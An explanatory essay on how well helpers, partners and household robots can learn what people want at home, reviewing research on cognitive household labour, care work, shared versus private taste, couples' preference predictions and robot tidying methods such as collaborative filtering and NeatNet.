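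*The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (Daminger, 2019) draws on interviews with 70 people from 35 couples. According to The Society Pages, they were graduates in the Boston area, aged 35 to 50, with a child under five, and Daminger interviewed partners separately. Each person had logged every decision they made outside work over 24 hours. Daminger sorted the examples into four activities: anticipating a need, identifying ways to meet it, deciding between them, and monitoring the result.

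The Behavioral Scientist article *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters* illustrates this labor with a mother called Chelsea, whose toddler was waking earlier and earlier. Chelsea foresaw that she would lose more sleep and asked other parents for advice. They told her about clocks that turn green when a child may get up. She compared several, bought one she could program from her phone, then watched to see whether it worked. A camera in the child's room would have recorded some early mornings and a new clock, but not what time Chelsea was hoping for or whether she would settle for half an hour less.

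Daminger found that people often had trouble seeing this work when their partner did it. Even the person doing it didn't notice some of it, such as keeping toilet paper in stock or spotting that a child's nails needed cutting. An observer might learn more about these tasks than an interviewer. If somebody always buys toilet paper when two rolls are left, an observer would learn the rule within a few months, even if the shopper had never noticed it.

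Women did more of the cognitive labour in 26 of the 32 different-sex couples. They were especially likely to lead in anticipating needs and monitoring results, whereas couples usually made decisions together. For example, both parents could explain why they had chosen their daycare centre, but in nearly every case the mother had started the search and drawn up the shortlist. A helper who asked only the father would hear good reasons for the final choice but might learn little about the centres the mother had ruled out.

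The woman does not always know best what a household wants. *Thinking Gender* (Daminger, 2022) covered 136 people from 76 different-sex couples with a wider range of incomes, and in about a fifth of the couples the man did more cognitive labour or the two shared it roughly equally. Daminger notes that the usual methods of measuring housework are less effective for cognitive labour. Her interviews show that a lot of household thinking is hard to see, but she didn't test how much of it an outsider could work out by watching. Some of it concerns facts that a helper could look up, such as when the car needs an oil change.

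### What workers never settle

An employer may be dissatisfied even with a worker who knows the household well. Jenna Proust, a wealthy employer in Hondagneu-Sotelo's study, trusted her former live-in worker, Martha, to buy the right coffee filters and to know that a child on antibiotics shouldn't have an allergy shot. But she found Martha loud and too familiar, and had come to prefer a quieter woman, Reina, though she considered Reina hopeless at dealing with the orthodontist. Jenna seems to have wanted a worker with Martha's knowledge but without the closeness that presumably helped Martha acquire it.

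Home carers also work under agency rules and care plans that can conflict with what clients and their relatives want. One worker told Leverton and colleagues that she got on well with a client's wife, except when the wife wanted something done one way and the agency's rules required another. A client with dementia complained that workers fussed over practical jobs when they could have stopped to talk, but those jobs were in the care plan. When a client can no longer explain what is wrong, even a strong reaction may be hard to interpret. A relative pointed out that someone who lashes out during care may have toothache. A worker who took this as a dislike of being washed would change the washing routine and miss the toothache.

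In another home, the researchers watched a client they call Beatrice become more and more distressed because she had to stay in bed. Social workers and the family had decided it wasn't safe for her to get up. She had been asking to go to the toilet, and shouted at her care worker, Audrey, to leave her alone. After 25 minutes, Audrey had stopped responding. Audrey knew what Beatrice wanted, but watching her longer or asking again wouldn't have told Audrey what to do about it.

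## How much do people differ in what they want at home?

Common sense seems to get a cleaner or carer through much of a first visit, but a sensible guess can still fail, as it did with the vegetable stew. How often such guesses fail depends on how much people's wants differ. Ana's population baseline of 55 out of 100 was an invented example, so we have to look to research for real figures. Psychologists have measured how much people agree about pictures, including pictures of rooms, and roboticists have asked hundreds of people where household objects go.

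### Separating shared taste from private taste

Suppose two people rate the same living rooms and their marks differ. They may have different tastes, or one may simply be a more generous marker, or one may have been in a bad mood that morning. In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp proposed a way to separate these explanations, which he called the beholder index:

beholder index = private variance ÷ (private variance + shared variance)

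Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Shared variance measures how much the average opinion differs from room to room. Private variance measures how far each person's opinions depart from that average, after allowing for how generous the person is overall. An index of 0 means everyone's opinions vary from room to room in the same way, and an index of 1 means there is no common opinion.

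Here are two invented people, Ruth and Omar, marking three rooms out of ten.

| Room | Ruth | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and bare | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Wood-panelled | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Full of books | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The room averages differ from the overall average of 5 by 1, 0 and 1, so the shared variance is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. Ruth's marks average one point above 5. If she shared the common opinion and was just more generous, she would give the rooms 7, 6 and 5. She gives 8, 4 and 6, so her gaps are +1, −2 and +1. By the same reasoning, Omar would give 5, 4 and 3, and his gaps are −1, +2 and −1. The squares of these six gaps average 2, which is the private variance. The beholder index is 2 ÷ (2 + 0.67), or 0.75.

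Ruth's generosity doesn't count in this version of the index. But perhaps she really does like living rooms more than Omar does, so Hönekopp also proposed a second version that adds differences in generosity to the private part. In the example they have a variance of 1, and the index rises to 3 ÷ 3.67, or 0.82. (Treating Ruth and Omar as the whole population keeps the arithmetic short. Researchers use dozens of people and pictures, and a statistical model that allows for both being samples.)

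So far we have assumed that Ruth's marks reflect only her taste. If she marked the panelled room down because she was tired, the private variance includes the effect of her tiredness, and we can't separate the two with a single set of marks. So researchers ask people to rate everything twice, in different weeks. They then multiply each person's gap in the first week by their gap in the second. If Ruth is two points below expectation both times, the product is 4, which counts towards private taste. If her gaps in the two weeks are unrelated, the positive and negative products tend to cancel out.

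*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to 95 women in Vienna, most of them psychology students. The women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and rated them again a week later. Among those who rated by their own taste, the index was 0.74 for the paintings and 0.36 for the faces. With only one session, random variation would have counted as private taste, and the index would have been about 0.81 for the paintings and 0.50 for the faces.

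Leder and colleagues asked the other women to guess what people in general would like. For faces, the correlation between this group's average ratings and the first group's was 0.98 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). For paintings, it was 0.64. People seem to know the common opinion well where there is one, but guessing what most people would like gives a helper little guidance when tastes differ.

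### Agreement about pictures of rooms

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared people's taste in faces, natural landscapes, the outsides of buildings, interiors and artworks. People rated how much the pictures pleased them. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) reports that they could also press keys rapidly to keep a favourite on the screen, and that on both tasks they agreed most with one another about faces, then landscapes, and very little about buildings or art.

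*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculates one measure of this from the original data, and *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) gives another.

| Pictures | Correlation between one person and the average of the others (Bruder and colleagues) | "Cross-observer agreement" (Chamberlain) |
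|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 66% |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 | 29% |
| Interiors | 0.40 | 12% for all architecture |
| Outsides of buildings | 0.38 | 12% for all architecture |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 8% |

The 12% probably means that two people's ratings of architecture have a correlation of 0.12, not that only 12 people in 100 agree about a room. Chamberlain doesn't define the percentages for this study, but uses the same term for an earlier one by Vessel, where it meant the correlation between two people's preferences. The other column is consistent with this reading. In a large group, a person's correlation with the average should be roughly the square root of the correlation between two individuals, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. The square root of 0.12 is 0.35 and that of 0.66 is 0.81, both a little below the figures Bruder and colleagues obtained.

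A correlation of 0.12 is so low that, if ratings follow a bell curve, two strangers choosing the nicer of two rooms would pick the same one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For faces, they would agree about 73% of the time. Careless answers don't explain the gap, since Vessel and colleagues found that people were about equally consistent with themselves for every kind of picture. Weinberger, Christensen and colleagues (2021) also found that responses varied less for natural landscapes than for built environments.

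These figures depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. If Ruth and Omar also rate a room with a burst pipe and black mould, and both give it a 1, the shared variance rises from 0.67 to 3.5 and the beholder index falls from 0.75 to about 0.33, although neither of them has changed their mind. A study of attractive interiors leaves out rooms like this, but a good deal of housework is dealing with milder problems of the same kind.

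Liking a picture is also different from wanting what it shows in your own home. Ruth can give the white room an 8 without paying for it, cleaning it or persuading anybody else to live in it. We can't tell from studies of pictures whether people agree more or less about their own homes than about photographs. They might agree less, because their belongings have histories, or more, because everyone needs somewhere to sit.

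### Where household objects belong

Taste matters less in practical wants. In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) wanted to test whether simulated robots could tidy a house without instructions, so they first had to establish what counts as tidy. They asked 372 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the surfaces in the room into those where the object belongs in a tidy house, those where it might lie in a messy one, and those where nobody would expect it. The researchers collected ten answers for each pairing of 268 kinds of object with 17 kinds of room.

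They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much people agree beyond what chance would produce. If two people would sort a surface the same way 40% of the time by chance, and actually do so 64% of the time, their agreement is 24 percentage points above chance out of a possible 60, so kappa is 0.4. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". About 90% of the data fell into these two bands, even after Kant and colleagues kept only the eight answers out of ten that agreed best. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment than about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which can reasonably go in a cabinet, on a counter or in the fridge.

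Even with this level of agreement, common sense ruled out most of the possibilities. The simulated houses contained 128 combinations of room and surface, and for about 70% of objects, a majority approved fewer than 20 of them. A robot that knew nothing about the household could therefore rule out about 85% of the places it might put a typical object.

Choosing among the remaining places is harder. Kant and colleagues gave one simulated robot perfect knowledge of the annotators' answers, so that it always put things where most of them approved. Even so, on average, only about 65% of annotators agreed with where an object ended up, and about one in three did not.

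That 65% is the closest these studies come to a population baseline for tidying, but it isn't comparable with Ana's 55. The annotators could approve several places for one object, which makes agreement easier, and they were describing tidy houses in general, not their own. They could distinguish top cabinets from bottom ones, but nobody asked them which shelf to use. Kant and colleagues also report no repeat answers, so we can't calculate a beholder index or tell how much of the disagreement came from carelessness.

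### Things with and without a fixed place

A mug may usually sit on a desk even if most people would say it belongs in the kitchen. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked when a robot looking for a lost object should go by what most people do and when it should consider who lives there. Two hundred people completed a short personality questionnaire and said, for each of 15 objects, which rooms they keep it in and what is usually nearby. They also rated how fixed each object's place is, which the researchers call rigidity, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets averaged at least 4.3. The other eleven objects, including mugs, keys, wallets and phones, scored lower, and chargers were in the bottom group, at 3.8 or less.

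The robot combines two sets of probabilities for where the object is:

prediction = α × personal prediction + (1 − α) × population prediction

α = (4.3 − rigidity) ÷ 0.5, but never below 0 or above 1

α is the weight the robot gives to the resident's profile. It is 0 for objects with a rigidity of 4.3 or more, where the robot uses only the population's habits, and 1 for objects at 3.8 or less, where it uses only the profile. Suppose an object scores 4.05, halfway between, so α is 0.5. If the population's habits give an 80% probability for the kitchen and 20% for the study, and the resident's profile gives 40% and 60%, the blend is 60% for the kitchen and 40% for the study. The robot tries the kitchen first.

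The prediction is personalized only by five personality scores. Li and colleagues tuned a language model on the survey answers and used it to generate two weeks of object movements in simulated homes for each of 16 personality profiles. They then trained a second model to predict an object's room from the scores. Two people with identical scores therefore get identical predictions, even if they keep their keys in different rooms.

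The same 200 people compared the personal and population predictions without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the personal one in 36.3% of comparisons for loosely placed objects and 28.4% for fixed ones. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), and it supports the idea that knowing the person matters more when an object has no fixed place. But even for loosely placed objects, they preferred the population prediction in almost two-thirds of comparisons. The more likely explanation seems to be that a ten-question personality test reveals little about where somebody charges a phone, though people may instead differ less about chargers than one might think.

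Using rigidity to decide when to personalise has a further problem. The score measures whether an object stays in one place within a home, and the method uses a high score as a sign that different homes keep the object in the same place. Both are true of toothbrushes. But if every household kept its spare keys in a fixed place, and each chose a different one, spare keys would score 5 and the robot would ignore the resident's habits when they were most informative. This may seldom matter when the robot has only eight types of room to choose from, but it would matter a great deal if the robot had to choose a shelf.

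Li and colleagues also relied on people's own accounts of where they keep things, and nobody checked the homes. Some participants may have described where their keys should be rather than where they usually are. This is a flaw in the data for a robot searching for lost keys, but it could be an advantage for one putting them away, since a person who leaves their keys all over the house may still want them on a hook.

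### Where common sense runs out

Common sense seems to work best when an object's use determines where it goes. People brush their teeth at a basin and wash dishes at a sink, so a helper can put the toothbrush and the dish soap in roughly the right place on its first day. Use leaves more options for a charger, which works at any socket, and for keys, which are as easy to pick up from a bowl as from a hook. It determines almost nothing about décor, and if ratings of interiors are any guide, the majority's taste predicts one person's little better than chance.

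Even with toothbrushes, no survey of other people's bathrooms will show which of the two in a couple's glass is whose.

But an unusual want can be easy to discover. The pictures on a wall and the socket someone uses for a charger are in plain view, and a visitor could learn both in an afternoon. Someone who shares the home has had years to notice them.

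## How well do people who live together know each other's preferences?

Someone who has lived with a partner for years has watched them cook, tidy, shop and complain for far longer than any cleaner or robot has, and could also ask them what they wanted. If years of watching and being able to ask were enough to learn what a person wants, couples should predict each other's preferences very well. Psychologists usually test this by having one partner rate a list of things while the other, out of earshot, guesses the ratings.

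### Fifty-eight couples and 118 pictures

*Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) reports the most useful of these experiments, because it also measured how consistent people's own ratings were over time. It tested 38 younger couples, who were about 24 and had been together for two years on average, and 20 older couples, who were about 69 and had been together for 41 years. Each person looked at pictures and short descriptions of 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs, and rated them from 1 ("don't like it at all") to 4 ("like it very much"). They then predicted their partner's ratings, and only an exact match counted as correct. Six to eight weeks later, 100 of the 116 people rated everything again.

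| How the answer was chosen | Everyone | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Copying one's own rating | 34.5% | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Partner's prediction | 40.2% | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Always giving the commonest rating | 39.9% | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| The person's own rating, weeks later | 53.1% | 55.0% | 49.9% |

(In the last two columns, the commonest rating is the commonest in that age group.)

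These are real counterparts to Ana's invented scores. Self-consistency was 28.1 percentage points above chance. Partners scored 15.2 points above chance, or 54% of that gap, and guessing the most common rating scored 14.9 points above, or 53%. The 0.3-point difference is about 40 correct answers out of nearly 14,000, well within the margin of error.

Partners did best on food (45.8%), then films (41.5%), and worst on kitchens (33.1%), the only part of the test that concerned the home itself. People also said they cared least about the kitchens. People changing their minds explains only a little of the low kitchen score, since partners matched 35.4% of the kitchen ratings that people repeated exactly at the second session.

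After four decades together, the older couples predicted each other's preferences less accurately than couples who had been together for two years. They also did worse than a stranger would have done by guessing the most common rating in their age group.

### Do partners really add nothing?

The experiment doesn't show that living with someone teaches you nothing about their preferences beyond what is generally popular.

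The popularity chart had an unfair advantage, because the researchers worked out the most common ratings from the same answers they then used them to predict. If all 116 people had rated everything at random, one of the four ratings would still have come out slightly ahead on each item by chance, and always choosing that rating would score about 30% instead of 25%. Among the 40 older people, it would score about 33%. The advantage is smaller when an item has a clear favourite, but even a small advantage would matter when the two scores are 0.3 points apart. It may also explain some of why the older couples did poorly compared with the most common ratings in their own age group.

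The partners did not have the chart either. At the second session, Scheibehenne and colleagues asked people to guess how a typical person of their partner's age and sex would rate each item. Younger people picked the most common rating for only 33.4% of items, and older people for 44.4%. Suppose the most common rating is right for 41% of people and each of the others for about 20%. A younger person who relied on their own idea of a typical rating would then score roughly 27%, or somewhat more if their wrong guesses tended to be the second most common rating. The younger partners scored 42.2%, so they must have known a good deal about each other. A robot given the chart would start well ahead of a human stranger and have less to learn from watching.

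The researchers also chose obscure items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles and films that had mostly never reached cinemas, so that nobody could remember what their partner had said about them. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can extend what they know about a partner's taste to something new, but it doesn't test whether they know everyday preferences, such as what their partner has for breakfast. Only 39% of the younger couples lived together. All of the older couples did, but living together didn't seem to help them.

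Finally, the partners had to predict how much someone would say they liked a picture. A man might be bad at guessing whether his wife would rate a kitchenette 2 or 3 and still know exactly where she wants the colander. None of the 118 items covered where things should go, what nobody should touch or how clean the home needs to be.

### Better evidence that partners know something

Pollmann and Scheibehenne (2015), in *An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy*, reanalysed the same ratings after reducing them to likes and dislikes. They wanted to exclude accuracy that came only from knowing that a partner is easy or hard to please. Suppose a woman likes 90 dishes out of 100, and her partner picks 60 at random and says she will like them. He will be right about 54 of them on average (60 × 90 ÷ 100) without knowing anything about her taste in particular dishes. The researchers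 divided the number of likes each person predicted correctly by the number expected from luck, and did the same for dislikes. A ratio of 1 means no knowledge of the partner's specific tastes, and the ratios were above 1 on average for food, films and kitchens.

This correction allows for how many kitchens a person likes but not for how popular each kitchen is. If nearly everybody hated one orange kitchen, someone who predicted that their partner would hate it would raise their ratio without knowing anything about their partner's particular tastes.

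In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, Swann and Gill (1997) had one member of each of 57 dating couples rate how much they enjoyed 37 activities, including cleaning their room, going to a bar and playing board games. The other member predicted the ratings. The average correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.57. The researchers then compared each person's ratings with predictions that a member of another couple had made about their own partner. That correlation was 0.28, roughly what general knowledge of people can achieve. The rest of the agreement must have come from knowing the particular person or from being like them.

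None of these 57 couples lived together, because Swann and Gill had left out the 22 who did. They say that including those 22 made no substantial difference to their conclusions. But they also followed 40 students who shared rooms in university halls and had not known each other before term. On nine activities, again including cleaning, the correlation was 0.44 at the start of term and 0.51 six weeks later. For mismatched pairs, it was 0.19 and 0.24. The roommates had much of this knowledge almost at once, and the improvement over six weeks was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

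These numbers are averages over all the activities, with no separate figure for cleaning. Enjoying cleaning also differs from wanting a clean room. A roommate could know that someone hates cleaning without knowing whether they mind crumbs on the desk.

### Does it help to live together longer?

The largest study, *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018; published in *Appetite* in 2019), used a nationally representative German panel. The 2,854 participants all lived with their partners and had been together for almost 29 years on average. Each couple rated six foods from a list of 18, such as honey, liquorice, peanuts and low-fat yoghurt, on a scale from 1 to 7, and predicted each other's ratings. The predictions were off by an average of 1.06 points.

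An average error of 1.06 points on a seven-point scale is hard to judge without a baseline. Tofu sausage was the least popular food on the list, with an average rating of 1.9. Since 1 is the lowest possible rating, a stranger who predicted a 1 for everyone would be off by only 0.9 on average. The stranger would do worse on foods that divide opinion, and partners may well have done better on tofu sausage than their overall average of 1.06. But the researchers don't report how far off a stranger would be over the whole list. They also didn't ask anyone to rate the foods twice, so we don't know how consistent people's own ratings are.

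The panel gives better evidence on how time together affects accuracy. Couples who had been together longer predicted each other slightly better, the opposite of the earlier result, but 30 more years together reduced the error by only about 0.15 points. The researchers suggest that the earlier result differed because the sample was too small and unrepresentative, the dishes were too exotic, or new couples are unusually attentive. They also cite a review of 27 studies that found no link between accuracy and the length of a relationship. The evidence suggests that people learn much of what they will ever know about a partner's tastes fairly early, and that later decades add little.

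What people do at home may matter more than how long they have lived there. Pollmann and Scheibehenne also tested 199 newlywed Dutch couples on 12 restaurant dishes. People correctly identified 78% of the dishes their partner would order but only 62% of those their partner wouldn't. This gap was 30 percentage points among people who seldom made dinner and 11 among those who cooked at least three times a week. The analysis was exploratory, and people who pay attention to others' dislikes may be more willing to cook. But cooks could plausibly learn about dislikes by serving the wrong thing and hearing about it.

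### The best possible score

The retest figure of 53.1% may also make partners look better than they were, because it isn't a strict ceiling on accuracy, as with Ana's two-answer questions. Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, use the term "magic barrier" for the limit that people's inconsistency sets on accuracy. Jasberg (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, explains that when a prediction is wrong, it may be unclear whether the system is at fault or the person's answers vary.

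With four ratings to choose from, the gap can be wider. Suppose that each time Ana rates a certain kitchen, she independently gives one of the four ratings, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. She will repeat her rating only 42% of the time (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), because either rating can differ from her usual one. A perfect predictor, who always chooses her usual rating, will be right 60% of the time.

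The same is true for any set of probabilities. Call them p₁ to p₄, and call the largest M. Then

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² ≤ M × (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) = M

Each square is a probability multiplied by itself. Replacing one of the two factors with M never makes the product smaller, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the left-hand side is at most M. The left-hand side is the retest agreement and M is the perfect predictor's score, so a perfect predictor never does worse than the retest.

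How far a perfect predictor can exceed the rate at which people match themselves depends on how their inconsistency is spread across items. If people had a fixed rating for 37.5% of the items and chose at random among the four ratings for the rest, they would match themselves 53.1% of the time, and a perfect predictor would also score 53.1%. If they instead gave their usual rating 71% of the time for every item, and gave the other three equally often, they would still match themselves about 53% of the time, but a perfect predictor would score 71%. These are the two extremes, so the best possible score in the experiment was between 53% and 71%.

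If the best possible score was 71%, partners closed only 33% of the gap between chance and that score, instead of 54%. Guessing the most common rating closed 32%. The stable tastes that partners failed to predict could therefore amount to between 13 and 31 percentage points. This range assumes that people's tastes stayed the same between the two sessions. If some people's tastes did change, a perfect predictor could have scored even higher on the first day.

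### Why partners get each other wrong

People often guess their partner's taste from their own, which psychologists call projection. In the kitchen experiment, partners were right 57.4% of the time when both had given an item the same rating, and 31.2% of the time when their ratings differed. Some of that difference is automatic, because someone who projects is right exactly when the two tastes match.

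When partners' ratings differed, anyone who predicted their own rating for their partner was wrong. Older people did this on 48% of these items and younger people on 37%. When they predicted a different rating, older people were right about 50% of the time and younger people about 54%. Older people therefore did worse on these items mostly because they projected their own preferences more often. They seem to have assumed that they and their partners had grown alike, but their ratings matched no more often than the younger couples' did.

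Projecting one's own preferences onto a partner can be reasonable when there is little else to go on. Couples gave the same rating to 34.5% of the items, compared with 30.5% for randomly paired men and women of the same age group. But people with plenty of information about a partner can misuse it. In *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences* (2006), the marketing researchers Davy Lerouge and Luk Warlop had people predict a partner's taste in bedroom furniture. Half of them believed they were predicting for a stranger, and they tended to do better, according to CBS News' *Why Our Loved Ones Hate Our Gifts*. In other experiments, the researchers revealed the partner's real opinion after each prediction. People took in this information but still based their next prediction on what they already believed about their partner.

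People also don't realise how often they are wrong. In the kitchen experiment, they thought they had matched 61.7% of their partner's ratings but had matched 40.2%. Their estimate was higher than the share the partners themselves matched when they repeated their ratings a few weeks later. Swann and Gill's dating couples thought they had exactly matched 21.8 of the 37 activity ratings but had matched 10.8. On activities, people's confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Among the roommates, average confidence on activities rose from about 63% to 72% in six weeks, while accuracy improved much less. This matters at home because someone who is sure where the colander goes won't ask.

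The person being predicted may be partly to blame for wrong predictions. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that partners tell each other white lies to keep the peace, which makes their feedback less reliable over the years. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

### Which of these mistakes would a machine make?

A language model's defaults can distort its guesses about a person, much as projection distorts people's guesses about each other. Researchers have tested this with "digital twins", language models set up to answer questions as a particular person would. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' average score on a scale of how quantitatively people think was almost identical to the real people's (3.573 against 3.579), but the twins differed less from one another than the people did. The researchers suspect that the twins drift towards the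 model's own average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where many models had a low average error but stayed close to what people in general would answer. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) found that popular models of the time overestimated how many people shared their views, a recognised human bias closely related to projection.

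A household robot with this fault would do well on average, but it would tidy every home in much the same way and be least useful to people with the most unusual preferences.

Some results for digital twins look much better than the couples'. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites models that reproduced people's survey answers 86% as often as the people themselves did, and others that reached about 88%. But by the same measure, the partners in the kitchen experiment scored 76% (40.2 ÷ 53.1), guessing the most common rating scored 75%, and guessing at random scored 47%. Scores on this measure are high because it counts answers that are right by luck or from knowing what most people think. The surveys and the kitchen ratings are also too different to compare models and spouses fairly. And the models had learned about each person from long interviews or hundreds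 of earlier answers, not from watching them.

A machine's confidence may be a better guide to its accuracy than a person's. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a language model predicted individual people's answers on a seven-point scale and was off by 1.22 points on average. On the half of the questions where it was most confident, it was off by 0.97. The improvement is modest, and the confident half may simply have contained easier questions. But a robot could use even a weak signal to decide when to ask, which most of the dating couples could not have done with their own confidence.

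A robot also lacks a reason that couples may have for assuming they share preferences. *Accuracy and Biases in Newlyweds' Perceptions of Each Other* starts from the idea that seeing a partner as similar to oneself may make for a happier marriage. The German panel offers some support, since people who were happier with their family life projected slightly more.

White lies create false evidence of what people like, as does putting out a disliked vase when a relative visits. They would mislead a robot as easily as a spouse.

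## What can a robot learn from the way a home is arranged and used?

Besides listening to people, a robot can observe where they keep their things and when they use them, and it can learn some facts this way fairly easily. Hu and colleagues describe systems that work out who owns an object from who carries it, which could help a robot tell whose toothbrush is whose when a couple's toothbrushes look alike. Wants are harder to learn, because the robot has to infer where somebody would like things to be from where they are now. Roboticists have been working on this inference since at least 2015, when one group tried it with groceries.

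### Predicting one shelf from another

Online shops guess what a customer will like from the purchases of similar customers, a technique known as collaborative filtering. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied it to kitchen shelves. They asked 1,284 people online whether they would put two groceries, such as pasta and tomato sauce, on the same shelf. Each person judged between 28 and 36 pairs and answered no (which counts as 0), maybe (0.5) or yes (1). The computer predicts the missing answers with a sum:

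predicted answer = overall average + pair's tendency + person's tendency + match between pair and person

The overall average was about 0.375. The pair's tendency is how far people in general rate this pair above or below that average, so it is high for pepper and spices and low for candy and olive oil. The person's tendency is how readily someone puts things together in general. The last term accounts for personal taste. The computer gives each pair and each person three numbers, multiplies each of the pair's numbers by the person's matching number, and adds up the products. It adjusts all these numbers until the sums fit the known answers as closely as possible, and nobody sets in advance what they should mean.

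This invented example uses one number instead of three. Pasta and tomato sauce have a tendency of 0.05 and a number of 0.5, which happens to reflect that people cook them together. Mina, who sorts her food by meal, has a number of 0.6, and Joel, who sorts his by packaging, has a number of −0.4. Both have a personal tendency of 0.1. The prediction for Mina is 0.375 + 0.05 + 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.825, which is closest to yes. The same calculation for Joel gives 0.325, which is closest to maybe.

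The robot first needs to know whether a new person would keep a few pairs of items together. It can ask, or it can see whether the items already stand together on the person's shelves. It then groups the remaining items so that pairs it predicts the person would want together share a shelf wherever possible.

Given 12 of a person's answers, the method predicted 64.6% of their other answers exactly. Rounding the average answer to each pair gave 49.8%, but this is a weak comparison. If half of people say yes to a pair and half say no, the average is 0.5 and the prediction is "maybe", which is wrong for all of them. Predicting the most common answer would be right half the time. Since 47.9% of all answers were no, predicting "no" for every pair would have done almost as well as the average.

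In a second test, closer to housework, fifteen people sorted 17 groceries onto up to six shelves. Abdo and colleagues then removed some items at random and had the computer put them back based on where the rest stood. With one item missing, it chose the wrong shelf 19% of the time. It was wrong 36% of the time when it used average tastes and the same view of the shelves, and more than 72% of the time when it placed items at random. About two-thirds of the improvement over chance therefore came from average tastes, and the rest from the person's own. With ten items missing, the error rate was 41% for the method and 54% for average tastes.

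Fifteen other people tried the same task on a stranger's shelves. They misplaced 7% of items when two were missing and 33% when ten were. The results varied a lot from shelf to shelf, but with ten items missing, people did better than a computer using more than a thousand people's answers. It seems people can infer a good deal about an owner's system from a half-filled shelf.

Even answers about every pair of items were often not enough to arrange them the way a person wanted. Sixteen people said yes or no to putting each of the 55 possible pairs of 11 items together, and a computer arranged the items accordingly. Only five people accepted the result unchanged, and on average people moved two items. This was partly because of the method for choosing the number of shelves, but answers about pairs can also conflict. Someone may want pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice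 with tomato sauce. They have to resolve such conflicts when they fill a shelf, so a robot can learn from the shelf how they did it.

### Compressing a person into a few numbers

Someone laying a table cares about centimetres as well as groups. Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, built a system called NeatNet that predicts exact positions. It consists of two neural networks. The first, the encoder, takes in an arrangement as a set of objects, each with an identity and a position. It combines each object's entry with those of all the others and reduces the result to a short list of numbers, the person's preference vector. The second network, the decoder, receives the vector and the objects' identities but not their positions, and has to put everything back where the person had it. Training adjusts both networks to make this total as small as possible:

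total = squared distance between predicted and actual positions + β × penalty for unusual vectors

β is a weight that the designers choose, and the penalty keeps people's vectors fairly close together. The vector is too short to hold the position of every object, so the networks do best by storing facts that settle several positions at once.

Kapelyukh and Johns cut the vector to two numbers to plot it. In the dining table scene, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters, which makes sense because handedness affects several objects at once. In two abstract scenes of coloured shapes, people who sorted by colour were separate from those who sorted by shape.

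The data came from 75 people who followed a link on social media and spent about five minutes in total arranging scenes in a simulator. NeatNet trained on the arrangements made by 67 of them. The other eight rated NeatNet's arrangements from 0 to 10 for how well each one matched their own idea of tidy.

| How the computer arranged the scene | Dining table | Office desk |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of each object among the training users | 2.34 | 2.22 |
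| A tidy but impersonal method | 6.98 | 7.82 |
| An exact copy of the person's own arrangement | 8.60 | 9.18 |
| NeatNet | 9.12 | 8.90 |

NeatNet had already seen how each of the eight people arranged the same scene, so its ratings of 9.12 and 8.90 measure how well it can restore a table or a desk after someone has messed it up. That is useful, but copying the earlier arrangement works about as well. NeatNet's slight lead on the dining table may come from straightening things the person had placed crookedly, though with eight raters it could also be luck. Comparing the impersonal method with the copy is more informative, because it shows that ignoring the individual lowered ratings by 1.6 points on the table and 1.4 on the desk.

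In a stricter test, the researchers hid one object from the person's arrangement and had NeatNet place it. They compared NeatNet's error with the error from placing the object at its average position among the training users.

| Hidden object | Error of the average position | NeatNet's error |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 11.42 cm | 5.72 cm |
| Fork | 15.06 cm | 1.18 cm |
| Knife | 13.48 cm | 1.44 cm |
| Plate | 1.64 cm | 1.96 cm |
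| All four | 10.40 cm | 2.58 cm |

The average position is an even worse guide to forks than the average answer is to groceries. Suppose eight people in ten put the fork 15 cm to the left of the plate's centre and two put it 15 cm to the right. The average position is 9 cm to the left, where nobody puts the fork. Predicting that position would be off by 9.6 cm on average, compared with 6 cm for always predicting the more common side. NeatNet also had information about the rest of the place setting, and a knife on the right strongly suggests that the fork goes on the left. It had no advantage with the plate, because nearly everyone puts that in the same spot.

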